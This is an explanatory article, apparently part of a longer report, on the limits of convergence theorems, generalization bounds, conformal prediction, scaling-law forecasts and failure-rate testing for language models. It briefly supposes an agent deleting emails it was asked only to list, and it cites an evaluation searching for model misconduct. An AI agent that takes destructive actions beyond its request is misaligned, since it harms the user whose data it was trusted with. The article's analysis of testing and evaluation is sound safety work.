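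Mean-field theory, another way of taking the width to infinity, allows features to change. According to *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025), most mean-field convergence results cover only two or three layers. That paper proves convergence for any number of hidden layers, but its proof is for block coordinate descent, which updates parts of the network in turn, rather than ordinary gradient descent.

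### Training at the edge of stability

A standard way to prove convergence without assuming a very wide network is to use the descent lemma, which guarantees that a step lowers the loss if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks usually train where this condition fails. The experiments computed each gradient on the full training set, so random batches can't explain the result.

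In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The step size was 0.01, so the lemma requires a sharpness below 200. The sharpness rose during training until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the most curved direction, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have grown forever, but here training recovered. The sharpness hovered around 200, and the loss kept falling over long stretches, although it rose at many steps. When they cut the step size in a similar run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

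A very small step size avoids this but makes training slow. In one comparison, a run that stayed below the limit took 3,700 steps, while one with a larger step size took 1,000. For a larger image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training used nearly infinitesimal steps. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports rising sharpness in language models of 7 billion parameters, using a measure that requires less computation. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the pre-training of language models with up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss at various moments with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on that. At many of these moments, the simulation was stable at the actual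 step size but diverged at 1.2 times that size, while real training stayed stable. This didn't happen with very small batches or after the step size had fallen far enough.

They found a second failure in every run. In some directions the loss curves downwards, like the top of a hill. On a quadratic loss with such a direction, gradient descent moves the weights away without limit, whatever the step size. Real training stays stable, so smaller steps don't make the quadratic approximation valid over a long run.

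Some theories now describe what happens at the edge of stability. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rigorous analysis, but for a simple function constructed for the purpose. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out the swings and derives an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation predicts long stretches of training accurately, but it can feasibly be solved only for small networks and may not work well with ReLU. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the swings, which reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then settles. The evidence for both equations is their match with recorded runs, so they are closer to good forecasts than to guarantees.

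### Convergence proofs from 2026

Two recent theorems show, without assuming that the kernel stays fixed, that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The loss can still be high at such a point. For example, the model f = w₁w₂x has a zero gradient when both weights are 0, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, whatever the target is.

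*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a broad family of networks that includes a common type of transformer. For nearly all starting weights, training gets close to a stationary point, and every stationary point outside a set of weights with zero volume has the lowest possible loss. The result requires one layer to have more units than the number of training examples times the number of values in each. This is far fewer units than the kernel proofs need, but it is still more than 153 million for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The result also assumes squared loss, full-batch training and a condition on the shape of the loss near a stationary point. Any smooth loss meets that condition, but an unfavourable shape can force the steps to be very small.

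In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) remove Wang's width requirement, which they call "highly unrealistic". Their theorem holds for feedforward networks, which are plain stacks of layers, of any width and depth, with any data and starting weights. The activation function has to be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The step size shrinks as the weights grow, following a formula that makes the loss fall at every step. After T steps of training an L-layer network, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L). Making this bound ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many steps for a two-layer network and 10¹⁰ times as many for a ten-layer network.

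The main weakness is that the step size is too small to be practical. For a four-layer tanh network with 512 units per hidden layer, trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images from typical starting weights, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, updates that small would leave practically every weight unchanged. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced the formula's constants with a number they tuned. Training was then faster and steadier than with a fixed step size, which supports the idea of shrinking steps as the weights grow, but the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

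### Assumptions that fail for large language models

When an assumption fails, the theorem's conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer proves it. The training of large language models breaks most of the assumptions above:

- The layers are too narrow. Developers train on billions or trillions of examples, but a layer has thousands or tens of thousands of units, so neither the kernel proofs nor Wang's theorem applies.
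- The features change during training. If they didn't, pre-training would be no better than a random start for later tasks.
- The loss can't reach zero. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no weights can predict every next word with certainty. The margin theorems need a model that fits all the training data.
- Each step uses a random batch and usually a variant of Adam. Most of the theorems are about plain gradient descent on the full training set, and the results for Adam show that both differences can change which solution training finds.
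- The steps are often too large for the descent lemma, and the step sizes for which Mu and Klabjan proved convergence are far too small to use.
- Training stops after a limited number of steps. The margin theorems describe a limit that even the two-weight classifier approaches extremely slowly.
- The objective changes between pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the training data also change with the weights, while all of these theorems assume a fixed set of examples.

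## Bounds on the average error over new data

The convergence theorems cover only the loss on the training data. Statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on the average error over new inputs. These bounds require almost no knowledge of how the training run went, but they rely on a strong assumption about where the new inputs come from.

### Independent draws from one distribution

The bound assumes that the examples used to compute it and the inputs the model later receives are all independent draws from the same distribution. For claim B, each test question has to come from the same source as users' future questions, and the selection of one question must not affect the selection of any other. Ten thousand questions from a hundred patients aren't independent draws, because questions from one patient tend to resemble each other.

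Suppose someone picks a model before looking at n such examples. The model's true error is its average error over the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on the examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples and t = 0.02, the bound is about 1 in 3,000.

A trained model doesn't meet this condition, because training picks it for doing well on those examples. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, on average one of them gets all ten right by chance. A bound for trained models has to allow for the number of models that training could have picked.

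### A bound from the length of a description

One way to count the models is to measure how many bits it takes to write one down:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that turns each string of b bits into a model. There are 2ᵇ strings, so the code covers at most 2ᵇ models.
2. For each model, the chance of a gap larger than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that any of them has such a gap is at most the sum of these chances, 2ᵇ · e^(−2nt²).
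3. Set this sum equal to a small number δ and solve for t.

The result holds for all 2ᵇ models at once, so it also holds for the one that training picks. With probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a model coded in 1 million bits, 10 million examples and δ = 0.05, b·ln 2 is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 20 million gives 0.0347, and the square root of that, about 0.19, is the term added to the training error. With probability at least 95% over the draw of examples, a model with a training error of 5% therefore has a true error of at most about 24%. Lowering δ to one in a billion barely changes the result. The added term depends almost entirely on the ratio of b to n, so using four times as many examples halves it.

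The code has to be fixed before training. Otherwise someone could train a model and then assign it the one-bit string "1". The code can use strings of different lengths, though this requires a few extra bits.

### Why counting parameters gave empty bounds

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the formula adds about 19 to the training error, which gives an upper limit of about 1,900% on the error rate. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes bounds above 100% error, like this one, as vacuous.

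"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" showed that a better way of counting parameters would not have helped. Its main experiment replaced every training label with a random one, leaving nothing to learn, and kept the network and training settings unchanged. The network still fitted 100% of the training labels, but it got 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, it fitted them equally well and got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

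Any bound calculated only from the architecture, the number of examples and the training error must be the same for the two CIFAR-10 runs, because these are practically the same in both. The bound has to hold for the run with random labels, where the true error is 90%, so it can't be lower than 90% for the run with true labels. This rules out useful bounds from the classical measures of how flexible a family of models is, such as the VC dimension. Standard ways of discouraging complicated solutions don't explain the difference either. Using two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as how a learning algorithm can generalise well although its class of models isn't simple.

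The description-length bound avoids this problem because it depends on the particular model that training found. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels has to encode them, which takes about 166,000 bits for almost any random labelling. The formula then adds 1.07 to the training error, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. True labels have regularities, and a network that captures them may have a much shorter description. Reducing the added term to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would require describing the network in about 36,000 bits, or one bit for every 46 parameters.

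PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalises the idea. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible models that is chosen before the data is seen. Training then produces a second distribution, and the bound applies to the average error of a model drawn from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution departs from the prior, replaces b·ln 2.

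Suppose one region of the possible weights has a thousandth of the prior's probability, and every model in it fits the data. If training returns the prior restricted to that region, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 (about ten bits), even if writing down any single model in the region would take millions of bits. If training instead returns a single model to which the prior gave probability 2⁻ᵇ, the divergence is again b·ln 2.

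### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a token is 3 bits if it gives that token a probability of 1/8, and 15.62 bits if it guesses at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens that the GPT-2 models use. Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a known maximum, but this loss is infinite when the model gives the actual token a probability of zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) caps the loss by mixing a little random guessing into every prediction.

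One paper counted each document as one example, since tokens within a document depend on each other. That left few examples, so the model needed a very short description. The paper started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce and trained only a small set of numbers that determine all the changes to those weights. For a model with 124 million parameters, it proved a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token. This compressed model had a measured loss of 10.53 bits and often wrote ungrammatical text, so it had little practical use. An ordinarily trained model of the same size had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits.

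In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. The difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text is. The sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds. Azuma's inequality limits how far this sum strays from zero. The resulting formula is nearly the same as before, but n is now 9 billion for one text collection and 1.2 trillion for another. With n this large, the description can be long enough for a good model, and the researchers only had to round the weights after ordinary training.

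The first row of the table comes from the 2023 paper and the others from the 2024 one. Each weight in Meta's LLaMA2 models is rounded to 2 bits.

| Model | Unit counted as one example | Loss at most (bits per token) | Loss from random guessing | Wrong next token at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters | document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
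| LLaMA2, 7 billion | token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | token | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The largest LLaMA2 model predicts text best but has the worst bound. Its description takes about 140 billion bits, so the formula adds roughly 20 percentage points to the share of wrong tokens, compared with 6 points for the smallest model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grow along with their size, so a larger model has more examples to offset its longer description. Its inequality is also tighter because it uses how much the loss actually varies instead of the largest possible range. The paper concludes that models scaled up in this way provably generalise better as they get larger.

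### What a bound on next-token loss leaves out

These results limit a model's average error in predicting text, but not how often it states something false. "Lightning never strikes the same place" is usually followed by "twice", so a model lowers its loss by predicting that word, even though the saying is wrong. A prediction counted as wrong may also be a good synonym for the actual next token. Nor do the bounds cover what an agent does, such as whether it deletes emails it was only asked to list.

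The 2024 bounds cover even less. They apply to the average error when only the next token is drawn again and the text before it stays as it is in the data. When a model writes an answer, the preceding text includes its own earlier words, which didn't come from that data. Lotfi and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the quantity they bound and average accuracy on other tasks, but they tested this on only a few sizes of GPT-2. Versions of LLaMA2 tuned to be more useful in conversation had worse bounds than the originals.

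### Bounds on correct answers

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded something much closer to claim B, the share of tasks a model gets right. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a published model with 4 billion parameters, and treated it as part of the code, so that only the changes to it cost bits. Since the bound doesn't depend on how anyone found the final model, they could search without restriction and compress afterwards:

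1. Train a "teacher" version with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.
2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting only 3,984 numbers.
3. Round each of these numbers to one of five values.

For mathematics, the student's changes fit into 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training questions, the formula adds about 8 percentage points to the error bound. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the analysis also treats the random choices as an input and uses 64 sampled answers per question, which adds about one more point. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the proven accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy but above the original model's measured accuracy.

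The one weak point is the proof's assumption that the code doesn't depend on the examples, because the code includes the original model, Qwen3.5-4B. The questions came from public collections, several of them older than the model, so it may have been pre-trained on some of them. If so, the assumption fails. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) states explicitly that the underlying model has to be independent of the sample.

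Lamb and colleagues' own bounds are for judges, language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They adapted existing judges with changes that take very few bits to describe. In one setting, a judge with 32 layers gets one trained number per layer, stored in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. The usual method also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which raises the total to 576 bits. Sharing one scale among all layers cuts it to 80. With 10,000 examples, the simple formula above would add about 14 percentage points to the bound for 576 bits and 5 for 80. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, with which sharing the scale gave the best bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss they compared.

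Even an added 5 points is too much for claim B, which allows an error of 1%. A developer can remove the description length b from the formula by setting aside marked questions that played no part in training or in choosing the model, because the model is then fixed before anyone looks at them. If the developer uses those questions to pick the best of 1,000 versions, the choice adds ten bits back to the formula. For 10,000 questions, that raises the added term from 1.2 to 2.2 points.

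### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with any model and needs a calibration set of examples that have known answers and were kept out of training.

Take multiple-choice questions, and score each possible answer as 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so that a high score means a poor fit. With 99 calibration questions, the procedure is:

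1. Calculate the score of the right answer to each question.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the system returns the set of answers with a probability of at least 0.2. For a question whose answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, the set contains the first two. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that answer.

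The proof starts by ranking the score of the new question's right answer together with the 99 others. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving aside ties. The set contains the right answer exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

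For N calibration examples and an allowed miss rate α, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the threshold as the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine examples and 95% coverage (α = 0.05), the formula requires a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the system returns every possible answer. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

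Coverage is an average over questions too. If 80% of questions are easy and have 97.5% coverage, and the rest are hard and have 60%, the average is 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that averages can hide such differences, and that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual prompt from a finite sample without strong assumptions. Researchers therefore aim for coverage within groups of similar questions. In an experiment on text about inventions and landmarks, the adaptive method reached roughly the target in each category, while the standard one reached it only for the two combined.

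Free text has no short list of possible answers. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), one solution is to filter out the parts of a text that score badly, although aggressive filtering can leave little of use. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a system that either gives a single answer or abstains, and uses held-out calibration data to try to control the share of its answers that are wrong. This fits claim B well if the claim counts only answered questions. But a low error rate on those questions doesn't limit how often the system abstains, so a user would want to see both rates.

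### Claim B when the questions change

Suppose a developer draws 2,000 fresh questions about medicines from a large pool of exam questions, and the model gets at most 12 wrong. If the true error rate were above 1%, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore state claim B with 95% confidence for questions from that pool, answered by the same model with the same settings and marked the same way.

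Once the model is open to the public, one question in ten comes from a patient who describes symptoms in everyday words. If the model gets 0.5% of the examination questions and 15% of the patients' questions wrong, its overall error rate is 1.95%, almost twice what claim B allows. The calculation on the 2,000 questions was correct, but it applies only to the distribution those questions came from.

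If a distribution shift causes a share s of the questions to come from a new source while the rest still come from the old one, the average error rises by at most s. With a proven error of 0.8%, claim B still holds if the new source makes up no more than 0.2% of use. Using this bound requires noticing the new source and knowing s.

Changes on the developer's side have the same effect. The bounds for judges hold only while the judged model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its method of picking words and the distribution of users' prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation if any of these changes. A conformal threshold has the same weakness, because old and new scores are no longer exchangeable after such a change.

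A shift doesn't always make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the proven accuracy was above the original model's measured accuracy, and the student trained on mathematics did especially well on general knowledge. They could establish this only because they had questions from the new subject with checkable answers. Doing the same for claim B would require collecting patients' real questions and paying someone with medical training to mark the answers.

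## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

Checking claim B requires a finished model, but developers have to decide whether to pay for a large training run before they have one. They therefore train much smaller models and extrapolate from the results. This predicts the large model's loss fairly well, but its particular abilities much less well.

### Extending a curve

To find a scaling law, researchers fit a curve to the losses of several small training runs and read off the loss it gives for a larger run. The usual curve has a floor, the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. Suppose the floor is 1.6 and the factor is one half:

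| Size relative to the smallest run | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 0.1 | 1.7 |

If N is the relative size, the reducible loss is 0.8 × N^(−0.301), because 10^(−0.301) is one half.

The bounds in the previous section follow from stated assumptions about the data, whereas a scaling law is an observed pattern. Nobody has proved that the loss of a real language model must stay on such a curve, so the forecast of 0.1 assumes that the fourth run will continue the pattern of the first three.

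"Size" also hides a choice. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which has separate terms for the number of parameters p and the amount of training data d:

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers estimate all five constants from the small runs. Enlarging only the model does not change the data term. Two influential studies fitted curves to small runs and gave contradictory advice about how to balance model size and data. One concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, which led developers to train early language models on too little text. The other found in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how each study counted parameters and how carefully it tuned its small models.

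Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings people choose for a training run, such as the step size. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters more than anything else in the procedure. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

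Even a good fit becomes unreliable far from the data. If the third loss in the table were 1.82 instead of 1.80, the same kind of curve would give 1.74 instead of 1.70 for the fourth run, and the floor would move from 1.60 to 1.67, more than three times the measurement error of 0.02. In practice, Lourie and colleagues found that their laws held up over about a tenfold increase in size, but the estimated floors varied widely when they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs. They also compared two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. Curves with a separate floor for each design predicted that the trailing design would eventually overtake the other at sizes nobody had tested, but curves with a shared floor predicted that it would stay behind.

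### How forecasts of the loss have turned out

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the final loss and C is the amount of computation, to models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

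*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a more recent test with published errors, on models trained on particle-physics data instead of language. The researchers fitted their law to runs at ten levels of computation and then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst. These results are impressive, but errors look small when they are given as a percentage of the total loss. For the loss of 1.7 in the table above, an error of 0.66% would be about 0.011, which is 11% of the reducible loss.

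### Why a smooth loss doesn't fix task results

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a mistake in any step ruins the result, and each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time, compared with 36% at 95% per step and 67% at 98%. If a forecast puts the next model's per-step success between 97% and 99%, the model will complete the task between 54% and 82% of the time. Even a precise forecast of per-step success can therefore be of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the whole task.

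The loss is also an average over all tokens, and an ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and training raises the model's probability for the right answer from 1/32 to nearly 1. The loss on each of those tokens falls by about 5 bits, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0005 bits, so a model could learn to multiply without a visible change in the loss curve.

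Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.35. It gets the question right if the other three answers have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, but wrong if they have 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

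### How often task forecasts hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to the loss. Scores improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

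Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On one question-answering test, which of two training text collections looked better depended on whether the researchers measured the models' loss on web pages or on program code. A test of common-sense questions had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

The 39% is not a success rate for forecasting in general. It counts tasks that fit one simple family of curves, and a score that follows an S-shape counts as a failure even if a better method could predict it. Lourie and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to current practice. Two later studies are more hopeful:

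- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from computation. For runs up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, the average error was below 3 percentage points.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the records of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

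Forecasts with errors this large can help a developer choose between designs, but they are not accurate enough to settle claim B. The 2025 study also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy. Its method therefore cannot forecast an ability when every small model still scores near chance, which is when a warning about a new ability would be most useful.

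According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, a stronger regularity is that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they had the same pre-training data. Researchers can therefore compare designs by their loss alone, but they can't use this regularity to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached yet. The condition about data also matters, since developers change their data all the time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks, and it addresses the easier problem of ranking models instead of predicting their scores.

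Training after pre-training also makes abilities harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training models on the tested tasks can make their scores look more predictable, but it also makes the effect of scale hard to separate from the effect of a model's age.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks.

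Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can shoot up even if the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. In the 20-step task, the success rate per step rises gradually from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.98, but the success rate for the whole task appears to jump. When Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with continuous scores, most of the curves became smooth.

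This explains many jumps, but they still matter, because a user who needs all 20 steps cares about the all-or-nothing score. The smooth score helps only if someone measured it beforehand and can convert it accurately into the all-or-nothing one. Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite cases in which a sudden improvement remains after a change of score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the count behind the claim that most scores show no emergence, because Schaeffer and his co-authors used a very strict threshold for calling a result emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses the continuous measurements they called for and still reports abrupt changes inside models during training, though its small models are weak evidence about large ones.

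### Luck in the starting weights

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from chance. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that near the model size at which an ability appears, some seeds produce models with the ability and others produce models without it, with few in between.

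Suppose that at one model size, 20% of seeds give a model that scores 90 on some test and the rest give a model that scores 10. The average is 26. At a larger size, 80% of seeds give a model that scores 90, and the average is 74. The average rises with size, but every model still scores either 10 or 90. If a developer trains only one model at the larger size, even a perfect forecast of the average will miss that model's score by at least 16 points.

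Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the upper layer at random and continued training, with 80 resets for each mixture of data. These resets only approximate independent runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) instead uses ten separately trained versions of each model, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random moments in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is hard to find out whether the largest ones depend as much on luck, because few developers could afford to train ten of them.

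### A steady index and surprising benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does so partly because a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which it can't distinguish better models. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

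With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). The trend would have made a good forecast. A line through Epoch's scores for the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 reaches about 162 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This test is slightly easier than a real forecast, because Epoch estimates all the scores together and later results can change earlier ones.

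The trend before reasoning models was just as easy to draw, at 6 points a year. Extending it to June 2026 gives about 144. The earlier scores gave no sign that a new way of training would more than double the rate. For the end of 2026, Epoch's trend gives 169.9, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The width of that interval equals more than eight months of progress at the current rate, and the interval is valid only if the trend doesn't break again.

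Forecasts for single benchmarks can miss by much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

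The miss looks less dramatic in light of a reader's comment under the article. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were still too pessimistic, but solving two more problems than the earlier models combined is weak evidence that AI had advanced five years in a few weeks.

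### Aggregate and particular

A model's average score across many benchmarks is easier to forecast than its score on each one, because the individual errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 40 benchmarks are each off by about 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is off by only about 1.6 points. The errors don't cancel when one cause changes scores on many benchmarks at once, as reasoning models did.

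A developer who keeps the data and training method fixed can therefore closely forecast the loss of a moderately larger model. Anyone can roughly forecast how capable the best models will be in a few months if methods don't change much. Neither forecast shows whether a particular model will complete a given 20-step task or behave in unforeseen ways after fine-tuning. Claims B and C are about what a particular system does, so the evidence for them has to come from that system once it exists.

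## What testing can and cannot establish

A single failure disproves claim C, but a test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit depends on the number of trials and on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and someone tests it n times without seeing a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

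(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

The right-hand side equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean result would therefore happen at most about 5% of the time. After a clean result, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.0003. A rate that high would cause 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, but the test doesn't rule out 30,000. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only a little over twice as many trials, because the number needed is proportional to ln 20 (about 3.0) at 95% and to ln 1,000 (about 6.9) at 99.9%.

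A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has to restart the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested different weights. Testing new versions until one passes is also unreliable. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of 3/n, on average about one of them will get through n trials without a failure by luck.

Published tests are often much smaller than these numbers require. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation by Schoen and co-authors that found no case of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

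### Repeated prompts, unfamiliar inputs and unreliable judges

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, and that the tester recognises every failure.

Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts with 100 runs each. If a few prompts nearly always cause a failure and the rest never do, repeating each prompt adds almost no information. The test is then equivalent to about 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

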